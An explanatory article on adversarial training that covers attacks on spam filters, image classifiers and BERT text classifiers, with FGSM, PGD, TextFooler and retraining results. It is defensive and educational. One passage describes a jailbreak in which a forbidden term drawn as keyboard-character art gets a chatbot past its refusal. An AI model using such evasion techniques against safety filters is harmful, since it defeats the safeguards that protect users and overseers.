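# Adversarial training as a cycle of attack and retraining, and what its failure ratio measures

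## Adversarial examples and the cycle of attack and retraining

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. Developers search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, add them to the training data with the right labels, retrain the classifier, and repeat the search on the new version. The method developed through work on spam filters and image recognition, and people now attack and repair the safeguards of language models in a similar way. Researchers usually report progress as a failure ratio, the share of attacked inputs that the classifier still gets wrong.

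### Classifiers, loss and gradients

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and an image classifier picks an object's name from a list. The developer collects *training data*, a large set of inputs with their correct labels, rather than writing the classifier's rules by hand. A training algorithm then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called *weights*, until its outputs mostly match those labels.

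In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label. One was a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind at the time. It gives each word a weight equal to the natural logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. The weight is about 2.3 if the word is ten times as common in spam, and about −2.3 if it is ten times as common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, plus a constant for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold.

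Counting words is enough to set those weights, but not the weights of a neural network, the usual kind of image classifier, which passes the pixels through many layers of weighted sums. Training a network uses a *loss*, a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The training algorithm moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again, and repeats this many thousands of times.

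Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to adjust them and make the classifier right. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input, which shows, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. The attacker then uses this to change the picture so that the classifier gets it wrong.

### Two adversarial examples

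An *adversarial example* is an input altered, within stated limits, so that a classifier gets it wrong even though its correct label hasn't changed. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. The altered photographs look like the originals to a person, but AlexNet labelled all those shown in the paper "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

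Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial distortions do. On images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to 0% with adversarial distortions of about 0.06. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hard for a person to read, but a classifier still got 51% of them right.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a weighted sum. Suppose an attacker may change each of *n* pixels by at most ε, and the average size of a weight is *m*. If the attacker changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by ε × *m* × *n*. For an image of 784 pixels, with an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, that is 7.84, though no pixel has changed by more than a tenth of its range. If the attacker instead chose each pixel's direction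 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and with weights of equal size the typical shift would be about 0.28. This gap widens as the number of pixels grows. That is why an imperceptible change to an image can shift the sum a lot, and why a tester who tries only random noise will find very few adversarial examples.

The same arithmetic applies to spam filters, with words in place of pixels. A spammer appends words that are common in legitimate mail, each with a negative weight, until the total drops below the threshold. The advertisement is unchanged, so the message's correct label is still "spam". Lowd and Meek measured how many added words would get half of the currently blocked spam through. A spammer with no access to the filter could pick words that are frequent in news articles or old Usenet posts and rare in spam. This took 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against a maximum-entropy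 filter, which uses the same kind of weighted sum but tunes all the weights together. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 29 words against naive Bayes and 9 against maximum entropy. The maximum-entropy filter was more vulnerable to this second attack even though it was more accurate on ordinary mail, where it missed 31% fewer spam messages.

One of their results reflects earlier rounds of this contest. Adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam, because spammers had been padding their mail with random words for some time and the filters' training data now included such messages.

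### From spam filters to language models

Spam researchers studied adversarial attacks before image researchers did. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the work to 2004 and calls the belief that it began with neural networks in 2014 the field's main misconception. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between two players. The classifier moves first, assuming that nobody has tampered with the data. The adversary then changes its messages to get them through. Each change carries a penalty, so the adversary looks for the changes with the lowest total penalty and stops when the penalty exceeds the gain. A real spammer, similarly, will not alter an advertisement so much that it no longer sells anything. The classifier then adjusts to the adversary's changes, and the cycle repeats.

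Outside the laboratory, spammers and filter makers were already adapting to each other. Spammers misspelt words typical of spam and added harmless ones. In 2005 they began to put the whole message inside an attached image, where text filters could not read it. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures, and spammers then covered the images with random noise. Biggio and Roli note the irony that this noise resembled the distorted lettering that websites use to keep spam bots out.

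The 2013 results on neural networks turned a specialist concern of email security into a large research field. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) credits Szegedy's and Biggio's groups with independently discovering that year that gradients are an effective way to construct adversarial examples. It traces the earliest relevant work to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, further back than Biggio and Roli do. NIST counted more than 11,354 papers on attacks against machine learning from 2021 to July 2024.

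Language models are a new kind of target. Developers add safeguards so that a model will refuse certain requests, and these safeguards act as a classifier that separates requests to answer from requests to refuse. NIST describes an attack in which the user draws a forbidden term as a picture made of keyboard characters. A chatbot that correctly refuses the request when the term is written in plain English then supplies the harmful information. The two requests mean the same thing and should get the same response, so the drawn version fits the definition of an adversarial example even though it looks nothing like the original. For such attacks, "small change" has to mean a small change in meaning, which is much harder to measure than a change in pixels.

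### Threat models

An attack counts against a classifier only if it uses *permitted changes*, the alterations that the rules allow the attacker to make. For images, the rules usually let each pixel change by at most ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 for one colour photograph, which matches the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, and ε = 0.25 for handwritten digits, which people can still read afterwards. For spam, the rules might allow up to 100 extra words. Malware is harder to alter because a careless edit breaks the program. Biggio and Roli give the example of an attacker who avoids this by inserting code that never runs.

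A *threat model* states the permitted changes and the attacker's knowledge and resources. Many authors also include the attacker's goal, such as whether any wrong label will do or only a particular one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, on the ground that a claim of robustness without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If any change is allowed, an attacker can refute the claim by blacking out the whole photograph, while if the rules are vague, the defender can dismiss every successful attack as outside them.

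How much the attacker knows about the classifier makes a large difference. A *white-box* attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute gradients. A *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs, which may be a full set of probabilities or only the final label. A *grey-box* attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights. Dalvi and colleagues gave their adversary complete information. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and studied how an attacker could query a filter to learn enough to attack it.

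Finding the nine-word list against the maximum-entropy filter took nearly 69,000 test messages, while finding a list of twenty words took about 4,300. Lowd and Meek point out that 100,000 test messages are reasonable for a spammer who wants to deliver ten million emails, but that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only a thousand accounts. Recent black-box methods need far fewer queries, typically under 1,000 according to NIST.

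Few real attackers have the model's weights, and some use no optimisation. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. Attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images. The argument for white-box testing, which assumes the attacker has the weights, is that defenders want to know the worst case and that secrets leak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's design and training algorithm and query the model. It also objects to artificial limits on computing power, because a classifier that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second if the attack succeeds equally often on both.

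An *adaptive attack* is one designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. Lowd and Meek considered a spam filter that deliberately gives inconsistent answers, so that a spammer cannot tell from one test message whether a word helped. Their own word-finding procedures would fail against it. But a spammer who knew about the trick would send each test message several times and average the answers, so the defence would do little more than make the spammer send extra messages. A defender who tested only the original procedures would have reported complete success. According to NIST, researchers have a history of publishing defences tested against weak attackers, which stronger attacks then break.

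### The cycle in five steps

Adversarial training puts the defender in the attacker's position before anyone else gets there. In outline:

1. Train the classifier on labelled data.
2. Attack it, by searching the permitted changes for inputs that it gets wrong.
3. Label each adversarial example with its correct class, normally the class of the input it came from.
4. Add the labelled examples to the training data.
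5. Retrain the classifier, and go back to step 2.

One pass through attack, addition and retraining is a *round*. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, describe nearly the same procedure for spam. Their program attacks every malicious message in the training set, adds each altered version that is not already there, retrains, and stops when a full round produces no new messages. In their experiments that took between 5 and 20 rounds. Part of the appeal is that the cycle can be used with any learning algorithm without changing the algorithm itself.

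The rounds can also be less distinct. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training data throughout. Goodfellow and colleagues kept renewing their examples against the network's current weights, and reported that the trained network resisted their attack much better. The arrangements differ in the age of their examples. *Stored examples* are ones that an attacker made against an earlier version of the classifier and kept, and *fresh examples* are ones made against the current version.

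No theorem guarantees that adversarial training makes a classifier secure. NIST ranks it among the most promising defences, but observes that advances across the field rest mostly on experiment, and people adopt a defence because it appears to work. Their choice therefore depends heavily on how they measure whether it works.

### One hundred spam messages

The usual measure is the *failure ratio*, the fraction of attacked inputs on which the classifier fails. Papers also call it the attack success rate or the fooling ratio, and their formal definitions vary.

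Suppose a researcher takes 100 spam messages that a filter blocks and adds friendly words to each. Sixty of the altered messages get through, so the failure ratio is 60%. She adds the altered messages to the training data, labelled as spam, retrains the filter, and tests it on the same 100 altered messages. This time 10 get through, so the ratio falls to 10%.

The fall from 60 to 10 shows that the filter handles those 100 messages better, but it doesn't show why. The filter may have become less susceptible to friendly words in general, in which case a spammer with a new list would do about as badly. Or retraining may have made one list of words useless and left thousands of others as effective as before, so that a spammer who searched again would get 60 or 70 messages through. The filter could also have become stricter with all mail, in which case its users would start to lose messages they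 wanted.

Lowd and Meek ran a similar experiment with real filters. They split 10,000 test messages into two halves, added words from their lists to the spam in one half, retrained the filters on the result, and tested them on the other half. Under the strongest word list, the original maximum-entropy filter blocked 99.94% less spam than it did with no attack. After retraining, the loss was 0.15%. Naive Bayes went from a loss of 87.22% to a slight gain. This is better evidence than the invented case, which reused the same 100 messages, because the test messages were new to the filters. However, the word lists came from searches against the original filters, and the paper describes no new search against the retrained ones. Lowd and Meek still recommended frequent retraining, in the stated hope that a filter's owner can retrain it faster than spammers can find new words.

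## How adversarial examples are generated and labelled

Adversarial training can repair only the weaknesses that the attack finds, and it depends on correct labels for the adversarial examples. Copying the original input's label is safe for faint changes to pixels but much less safe for changes to text.

### One step along the gradient

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues is the simplest gradient attack. It needs the classifier's weights, an input with its correct label, and a limit ε on the change to each pixel or other feature. They based it on their weighted-sum explanation of adversarial examples.

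Suppose a classifier has three features and computes the score *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *b*. It answers A if the score is positive and B otherwise. An attacker who wants to turn an A into a B may move each feature by at most ε. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker shifts every feature by the full ε in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + |*w*₃|).

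Let the weights be 2, −1 and 0.5, the constant *b* be −0.3, and the input be (0.5, 0.6, 0.4). The score is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the answer is A, which is correct. With ε = 0.1, the attacker moves the input to (0.4, 0.7, 0.3). The score becomes 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.15 − 0.3 = −0.05, and the answer flips to B. The drop of 0.35 is ε times 3.5, the sum of the absolute weights. Of the eight ways to move all three features up or down by 0.1, only this one flips the answer.

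A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but over a short distance its loss behaves like a weighted sum in which the entries of the gradient are the weights. The attacker wants the loss to rise, so the change is

η = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the input).

In the three-weight example, the gradient of the usual logistic loss is about (−0.85, 0.43, −0.21). Its signs are −, + and −, so the move is the same as before.

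FGSM takes one gradient calculation per image. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with ε = 0.25 on a logistic regression model (a weighted sum) that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network that read all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers.

For logistic regression, FGSM is exact, since no other permitted change increases the loss more. For a network it is an approximation, because the gradient is computed at the original image and may no longer point toward higher loss once every pixel has changed by ε. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the best change. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) observed in *DeepFool* that on some datasets it cannot fool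 a network on every image, even when ε is very large. When FGSM fails on an image, a different change well within the limit may therefore still fool the network.

### Many small steps

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) uses the same information as FGSM but recomputes the gradient as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it a standard tool for both attack and training. It works as follows:

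1. Start from a random point within the permitted changes around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the permitted changes, by returning any pixel that has gone too far to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising. Then start again from another random point, and keep the result with the highest loss.

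Steps 2 and 3 together are *x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(gradient at *x*ₜ)), where Π is the projection. For example, if a pixel started at 0.50 and ε is 0.1, it can go no higher than 0.60. If a step of 0.04 takes it from 0.58 to 0.62, the projection returns it to 0.60. This method is more accurate than FGSM but takes more computing time. Forty steps from each of ten random starts require 400 gradient calculations per image, while FGSM requires one.

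PGD follows the gradient to increase the loss, so a single run can stop at a local maximum that is lower than another one elsewhere. To check how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended at many points, far apart from one another, but the losses there were very similar, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that there could be isolated higher maxima that their search had missed. They tested only their own networks, and a defence that makes gradients useless would stop PGD without removing any adversarial examples. Testers therefore often run PGD alongside other attacks, as the AutoAttack suite does.

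### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD keep the change to an input within a fixed limit, and each attempt either succeeds or fails. Other attacks look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

In the three-weight example, the inputs with a score of exactly zero form a plane between A and B. The shortest path to the plane is perpendicular to it, and its length is the score divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or 0.3 / √5.25 ≈ 0.131. The change is roughly (−0.114, +0.057, −0.029), mostly in the feature with the largest weight. The FGSM change above is longer by the same measure, at 0.173. But the shorter change moves the first feature by more than 0.1, which exceeds the limit used for FGSM. The smallest change therefore depends on how distance is measured, and robustness figures that use different distances aren't directly comparable.

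DeepFool, an attack proposed by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, extends this calculation to neural networks. It treats the network as a weighted sum around the current image, moves the image to where the nearest boundary would then be, and repeats this from the new position until the label changes. This usually takes fewer than three steps. DeepFool then enlarges the total change by 2% to make sure the image is across the boundary. The procedure is greedy, so it does not guarantee the smallest possible change.

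Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the distance DeepFool found for each image by the length of the image, treating its pixel values as one long vector, and averaged the results over the test set. The average was 0.2 for a small digit classifier and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, a large network that classifies photographs. They also estimated the distances with FGSM, using the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of images. The FGSM averages were 1.0 and 0.047, which would make the same two networks look 5 and 25 times as robust. Part of the gap comes from the measure of distance, because FGSM spreads its change evenly over all pixels. When they counted only the largest change to any pixel, the FGSM figure for the digit classifier was 2.6 times the DeepFool figure.

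Carlini and Wagner spend far more computation on each image. Their attack picks a wrong label as its target and looks for a change δ that minimises

distance(δ) + *c* · *f*(*x* + δ).

Here *f* is the highest score that the network gives any other label minus its score for the target, with negative values set to zero. It reaches zero only when the target scores at least as high as every other label. The constant *c* sets the trade-off between the two terms. If it is too small, the search barely moves the image and the label stays the same. If it is too large, distance has almost no effect on the search, which then changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest *c* that works, trying 20 values with 10,000 gradient steps each. Of the seven versions of *f* they tried, the best produced changes about a third as large as the worst did.

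This attack succeeded every time on 1,000 handwritten digits. If turning one black pixel white counts as a distance of 1, the average distance was 1.94 for the easiest wrong label to reach, 3.47 for one picked at random and 6.03 for the hardest.

An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image will succeed on nearly any model, because enough changes turn a 3 into a 7. A tester therefore learns little from a 100% success rate and reports the distance from the original image instead, which should grow if retraining has helped. To compare the results with those of a fixed-budget attack, the tester can count the images whose distance is below ε. The distance is only an upper bound on the classifier's robustness, since a better search might find a closer adversarial example.

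### Scenes instead of pixels

Gradient attacks can also change the scene from which an image is rendered. In *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) started from descriptions of three-dimensional objects, with numbers for properties such as rotation. A differentiable rendering program turned each description into an image, so they could trace the gradient of the loss back through the program to find which way to turn the object to confuse the classifier.

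Their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack cut the accuracy of an image classifier from 98.6% to 48.5%. Trying random rotations of up to 0.75 radians (43 degrees) either way cut it to 58.2%, and trial points spread evenly over the same range lowered it more than any of the gradient attacks did. The comparison was not fair, because the attacks and the sampling did not have matched limits. Still, guessing is more likely to succeed with a scene than with an image, because a scene has far fewer numbers to search than an image has pixels. The method can only find failures that the renderer can draw, and it is unclear how to measure distance when a change may combine a rotation with a new colour.

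### Spam features and words

Gradients are less useful when the input can't change gradually. A spam filter may record only whether a message contains the word "invoice", and nobody can add a hundredth of a word. Li and colleagues search one feature at a time instead. Their attacker tries to minimise

*Q*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + *c*(*x*, *x*₀),

where *f* is the filter's score, positive for spam, and *c* is the cost of moving from the original message *x*₀ to *x*. The search picks a feature at random, tries all its possible values, keeps the one that lowers *Q* most, and moves on to another feature. It stops when *Q* hardly changes any more. If the filter would still block the result, the search returns the original message, because the spammer gains nothing from altering a message that stays blocked.

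This search needs only the filter's scores, so it works against any kind of classifier, but it can miss changes that help only in combination. Suppose a filter ignores either of two words alone but treats the pair as a sign of legitimate mail. Adding one word incurs a penalty without changing the score, so the search adds neither. Li and colleagues run the search from several random starting points to reduce this risk. The search outputs only a list of features, so a spammer would still have to write a message that matches it.

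Attacks on whole texts usually replace words with near-synonyms. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which takes a text with its correct label and queries the classifier for its answers and confidence. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much each deletion lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Starting with the top-ranked word, it collects up to 50 candidates with similar meanings, using a table that represents each word as a list of numbers. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech, or that change the sentence too much according to a second program that scores similarity. If any remaining candidate makes the classifier mislabel the text, TextFooler uses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise it uses the candidate that lowers confidence in the correct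 label most and moves to the next word.

Jin and colleagues used it on BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. BERT's accuracy on short movie reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. The attack replaced about one word in six and used 166 queries per review. Much of the drop came from using the ranking to choose which words to replace. When they replaced the same share of words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

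TextFooler never reconsiders an earlier replacement and never rephrases a sentence. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of the first limitation. It used TextAttack, a software library for building text attacks, to combine TextFooler's rules about permitted replacements with a genetic search, which works on many altered versions of a text at once. The success rate rose from 91.1% to 95.0%, but the number of queries per review rose from 77 to about 3,200. The genetic search came from an older attack with a lower published success rate than TextFooler's. Since the genetic search succeeded more often under the same rules, TextFooler's higher published rate came from looser rules.

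People and language models can also write adversarial inputs, by rephrasing a whole request or inventing a new one. An invented input has no original to copy a label from, so someone has to label it.

### When the copied label is wrong

For the other attacks, the developer normally gives the new input the same label as the original. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to a kind of training in which a person labels new points that the learning program selects, except that here a rule copies the labels from nearby points. Li and colleagues likewise label every altered message as malicious.

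The copied label is wrong when a change alters the correct answer, and how often that happens depends on the task as well as on the size of the change. Jin and colleagues give an example from a task in which the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence "a kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running, so changing "kid" to "girl" in the second sentence changes the correct label. The same swap would hardly matter in a movie review. Morris and colleagues give an example in which even an exact synonym changes the correct label. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning, but the label changes if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

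Some of TextFooler's successes are of this kind. In one film review, it changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals". BERT's prediction switched from positive to negative, as many readers' would, and this counted as a classifier failure.

Researchers disagree about how common such cases are, partly because they asked their judges different questions. Jin and colleagues had people label original and altered texts without knowing which was which. The labels agreed for 92% of movie reviews and 85% of sentence pairs. Their judges also rated the similarity of the altered reviews to the originals at 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues object that people call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. They highlighted the changes and asked judges to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning.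 TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the older genetic attack 2.70, both below 4, the score for "agree".

They then tightened TextFooler's similarity limits until judges did agree on average, and added a grammar checker. The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset, for example from 86.6% to 10.6% on movie reviews. Some of the lost successes may have been valid, because strict limits also reject acceptable replacements. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) make this criticism in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, although they reached an even harsher estimate, that 96% to 99% of successful word-replacement attacks on BERT fail to preserve meaning.

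That estimate is extrapolated from ratings of single words. Hauser and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate individual replacements from four attacks, and counted a replacement as valid if its average rating reached "somewhat agree". For TextFooler, the best of the four, 24% passed when the workers saw the surrounding words. They then treated the replacements in a text as independent and required all of them to pass. At 24% each, a text with two replacements passes about 6% of the time, and one with three about 1%. Averaging over the actual numbers of replacements, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes were valid. They think the true share is lower, since several odd words together probably read worse than one.

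Neither study measured how many copied labels were wrong. A replacement can spoil a sentence's meaning without making its label wrong, as when a bad review still reads as a bad review. The figures from Jin and colleagues bear more directly on labels and suggest an error rate nearer 8% to 15%, though they come from only 100 altered texts and two judges per task.

### Retraining on wrong labels

A wrong label teaches the classifier a wrong answer, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw signs of this in image classifiers. Five further passes of training on DeepFool examples made their digit classifiers about 50% more robust by DeepFool's own measure. When they doubled or tripled the size of DeepFool's changes to the images before training, robustness fell. They attribute this to the larger changes, which can turn one digit into another, and show a 1 that becomes a 7. Training on FGSM examples,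 which also had larger changes, raised one digit classifier's error rate on ordinary images from 1% to 4.4%, while training on DeepFool examples lowered it to 0.8%. Wrong labels may not be the whole cause, because the extra training used only altered images, and heavily altered images look unlike anything in the test set even when their labels are right.

The evidence for text is weaker. Morris and colleagues attacked 9,595 training reviews, added the successful adversarial examples to the training data with labels copied from the original reviews, and retrained BERT. Adding TextFooler's 7,382 examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding the strict version's 825 slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust over five training runs. Jin and colleagues had reported that adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris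 and colleagues found large differences between runs and suspect that this gain came from a single lucky run.

Hauser and colleagues found that BERT can tolerate many doubtful labels. During training they replaced many of the words that mattered most to the classifier, favouring less similar candidates, and kept the original labels. TextFooler's success rate on restaurant and shop reviews fell from 90% to 30%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only from 97.3% to 97.1%. However, accuracy on ordinary reviews would not show whether BERT had learned to ignore differences between words that a reader would notice.

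A developer can instead pay people to check the examples. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per judgement and collected ten judgements per example. At that rate, checking their 7,382 TextFooler examples would have cost about $4,400, and a new round of attacks would need new checks.

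## How the examples are added to the data and the classifier retrained

After labelling adversarial examples, a developer must decide how long to keep them. Li et al. store every example and retrain the classifier in rounds. Goodfellow et al. and Mądry et al. instead generate new examples throughout training and use each one once.

### Gathering examples in rounds

Li and colleagues' retraining procedure, RAD (retraining with adversarial examples), keeps a list of altered versions of each malicious message. It retrains the classifier on the original data plus everything in the lists until a full round of attacks finds nothing new to add. Each search starts from the original message, not from an earlier altered version. RAD never removes a version from the lists, so each one stays in the training data in all later rounds.

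The lists contain only malicious messages, so adding them raises the proportion of spam in the training data. If the data starts with 1,000 spam messages, ten rounds could add up to 10,000 more, while the number of legitimate messages stays the same. A filter trained on this data might simply flag more mail of every kind. The developer could restore the balance by deleting some stored examples or giving them less weight, but would then lose the guarantee that Li and colleagues prove for RAD. They report that the extra spam did little harm in practice.

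They tested RAD on the Enron collection of emails, with the frequencies of 2,000 words as inputs, and on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with its 784 pixels as inputs. On each dataset they trained three classifiers, both in the ordinary way and with RAD: logistic regression, a support vector machine (another weighted sum, with a different loss) and a neural network with three hidden layers. They also varied how fast the attacker's penalty grows as the attacker changes an input more. When the penalty grew slowly, the ordinary classifiers did much worse under attack, while the retrained ones did about equally well whatever the penalty. On test data with no attacker, the retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones and were sometimes better.

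An earlier method by two of the same researchers solves for the classifier and the attacker's best replies together, but it can handle only 10 to 30 features. On a version of the Enron data with 30 words, RAD did nearly as well and ran much faster.

Most of these tests used the same kind of search that had produced the training examples, which favours the retrained classifiers. Li and colleagues made the test attacks differ from the training attacks in two ways. First, they trained a filter against one formula for the attacker's penalty and attacked it with another, and the filter remained robust. Second, they used data from an experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. They generated training examples from a model of how those people behaved, then tested the filter on the people's actual emails. Retraining again made the filter clearly more robust,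 though ten emails is a small sample and the people were much weaker attackers than the automatic search.

### Fresh examples in every batch

A neural network learns from small groups of inputs called batches, and its weights change after each one. An example that fooled the network early in training may have no effect a thousand batches later. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore compute a new FGSM example for every image in every batch, and train on the mixed loss

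α · *J*(*x*) + (1 − α) · *J*(*x* + ε · sign(gradient)).

Here *J* is the ordinary loss, *x* is the original image, and α is the weight on the original. They set α to 0.5 as an initial guess. It worked well enough that they tried no other value.

Adversarial training cut the digit network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network misclassified an adversarial example, its confidence in the wrong answer was still high, averaging 81.4%.

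They also tested each network on examples made against the other. Examples made on the old network fooled the new one 19.6% of the time, and examples made on the new network fooled the old one 40.9% of the time. The 19.6% is slightly higher than the 17.9% for FGSM run directly on the new network, even though an attacker with the new network's weights should do at least as well as one with the old network's. FGSM must have missed adversarial examples on some images, so 17.9% understates how often an attacker could fool the new network.

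As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size added. A network trained with noise that moved every pixel up or down by the full ε got 86.2% of FGSM examples wrong. One trained with noise that moved each pixel by a random amount up to ε got 90.4% wrong. The improvement from adversarial training therefore came from searching for harmful changes.

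Adversarial training also reduced the error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network had an error rate of 1.14%, worse than the small one, but adversarial training lowered this to an average of 0.782% over five runs. They decided when to stop training by watching the error on adversarial versions of held-out images, because the error on the ordinary versions had levelled off.

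### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues drop the clean images and train only on the worst permitted version of each one. Their objective is

min over weights θ of the average of [ max over permitted changes δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ],

where *L* is the loss, *x* an input and *y* its correct label. The *inner problem*, the maximum, is to find the change that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed, which is what an attacker does. The *outer problem*, the minimum, is to find weights that keep this worst-case loss low, which is what training does.

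The three-weight classifier used earlier to explain FGSM illustrates both the inner and outer problems. It had weights 2, −1 and 0.5, a constant of −0.3 and a limit of ε = 0.1. On the original input, its score is 0.3 and its logistic loss is about 0.55. The solution to the inner problem is the worst permitted change, which lowers the score to −0.05, flipping the answer, and raises the loss to 0.72. The outer problem is to adjust the weights and constant to lower the loss at this altered input. A step of size 0.1 moves the weights to about 2.02, −0.96 and 0.52, and the constant to −0.25. After this step, the lowest score a new attack can reach is 0.04, so the answer stays correct, and the worst-case loss falls to 0.67.

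This step treats the attacker's change as fixed, although the attacker would respond to new weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut. If the attack has found the exact worst-case input and the loss is smooth, the ordinary gradient at that input also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, since their loss has kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues still found that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

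They trained one network on MNIST with ε = 0.3 and 40 PGD steps per image. They trained another on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 7 steps and ε = 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness levels. They ran PGD from only one random start per image because each later pass through the data would use a new one. The table gives each network's accuracy on the whole test set. Accuracy under attack is called *robust accuracy*, the share of all test inputs that the network still classifies correctly.

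| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, longest run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD examples made on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

An MNIST network with ordinary training reached 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM, so the gain from adversarial training was large. But longer attacks kept finding more failures, and even the lowest figures measure accuracy only against the particular attacks used. The copy in the last row had also been adversarially trained. Examples made on a CIFAR-10 copy with ordinary training barely worked, leaving accuracy at 86.0%. The protection also depended on the limit used in training. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker's ε rose slightly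 above 0.3.

### Clean data, attack strength, size and cost

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared networks trained on clean images only, on half clean and half adversarial images, and on adversarial images only. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, their accuracy on clean images was 92.2%, 84.7% and 79.6% respectively, and their accuracy under attack was 0%, 37.6% and 41.9%. Replacing the clean half with adversarial images raised accuracy under attack by about four points but lowered accuracy on clean images by about five, so a developer who expects few attacks has a good reason to keep some clean data. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, keeping the clean half lowered accuracy under attack only from 89.9% to 89.5%.

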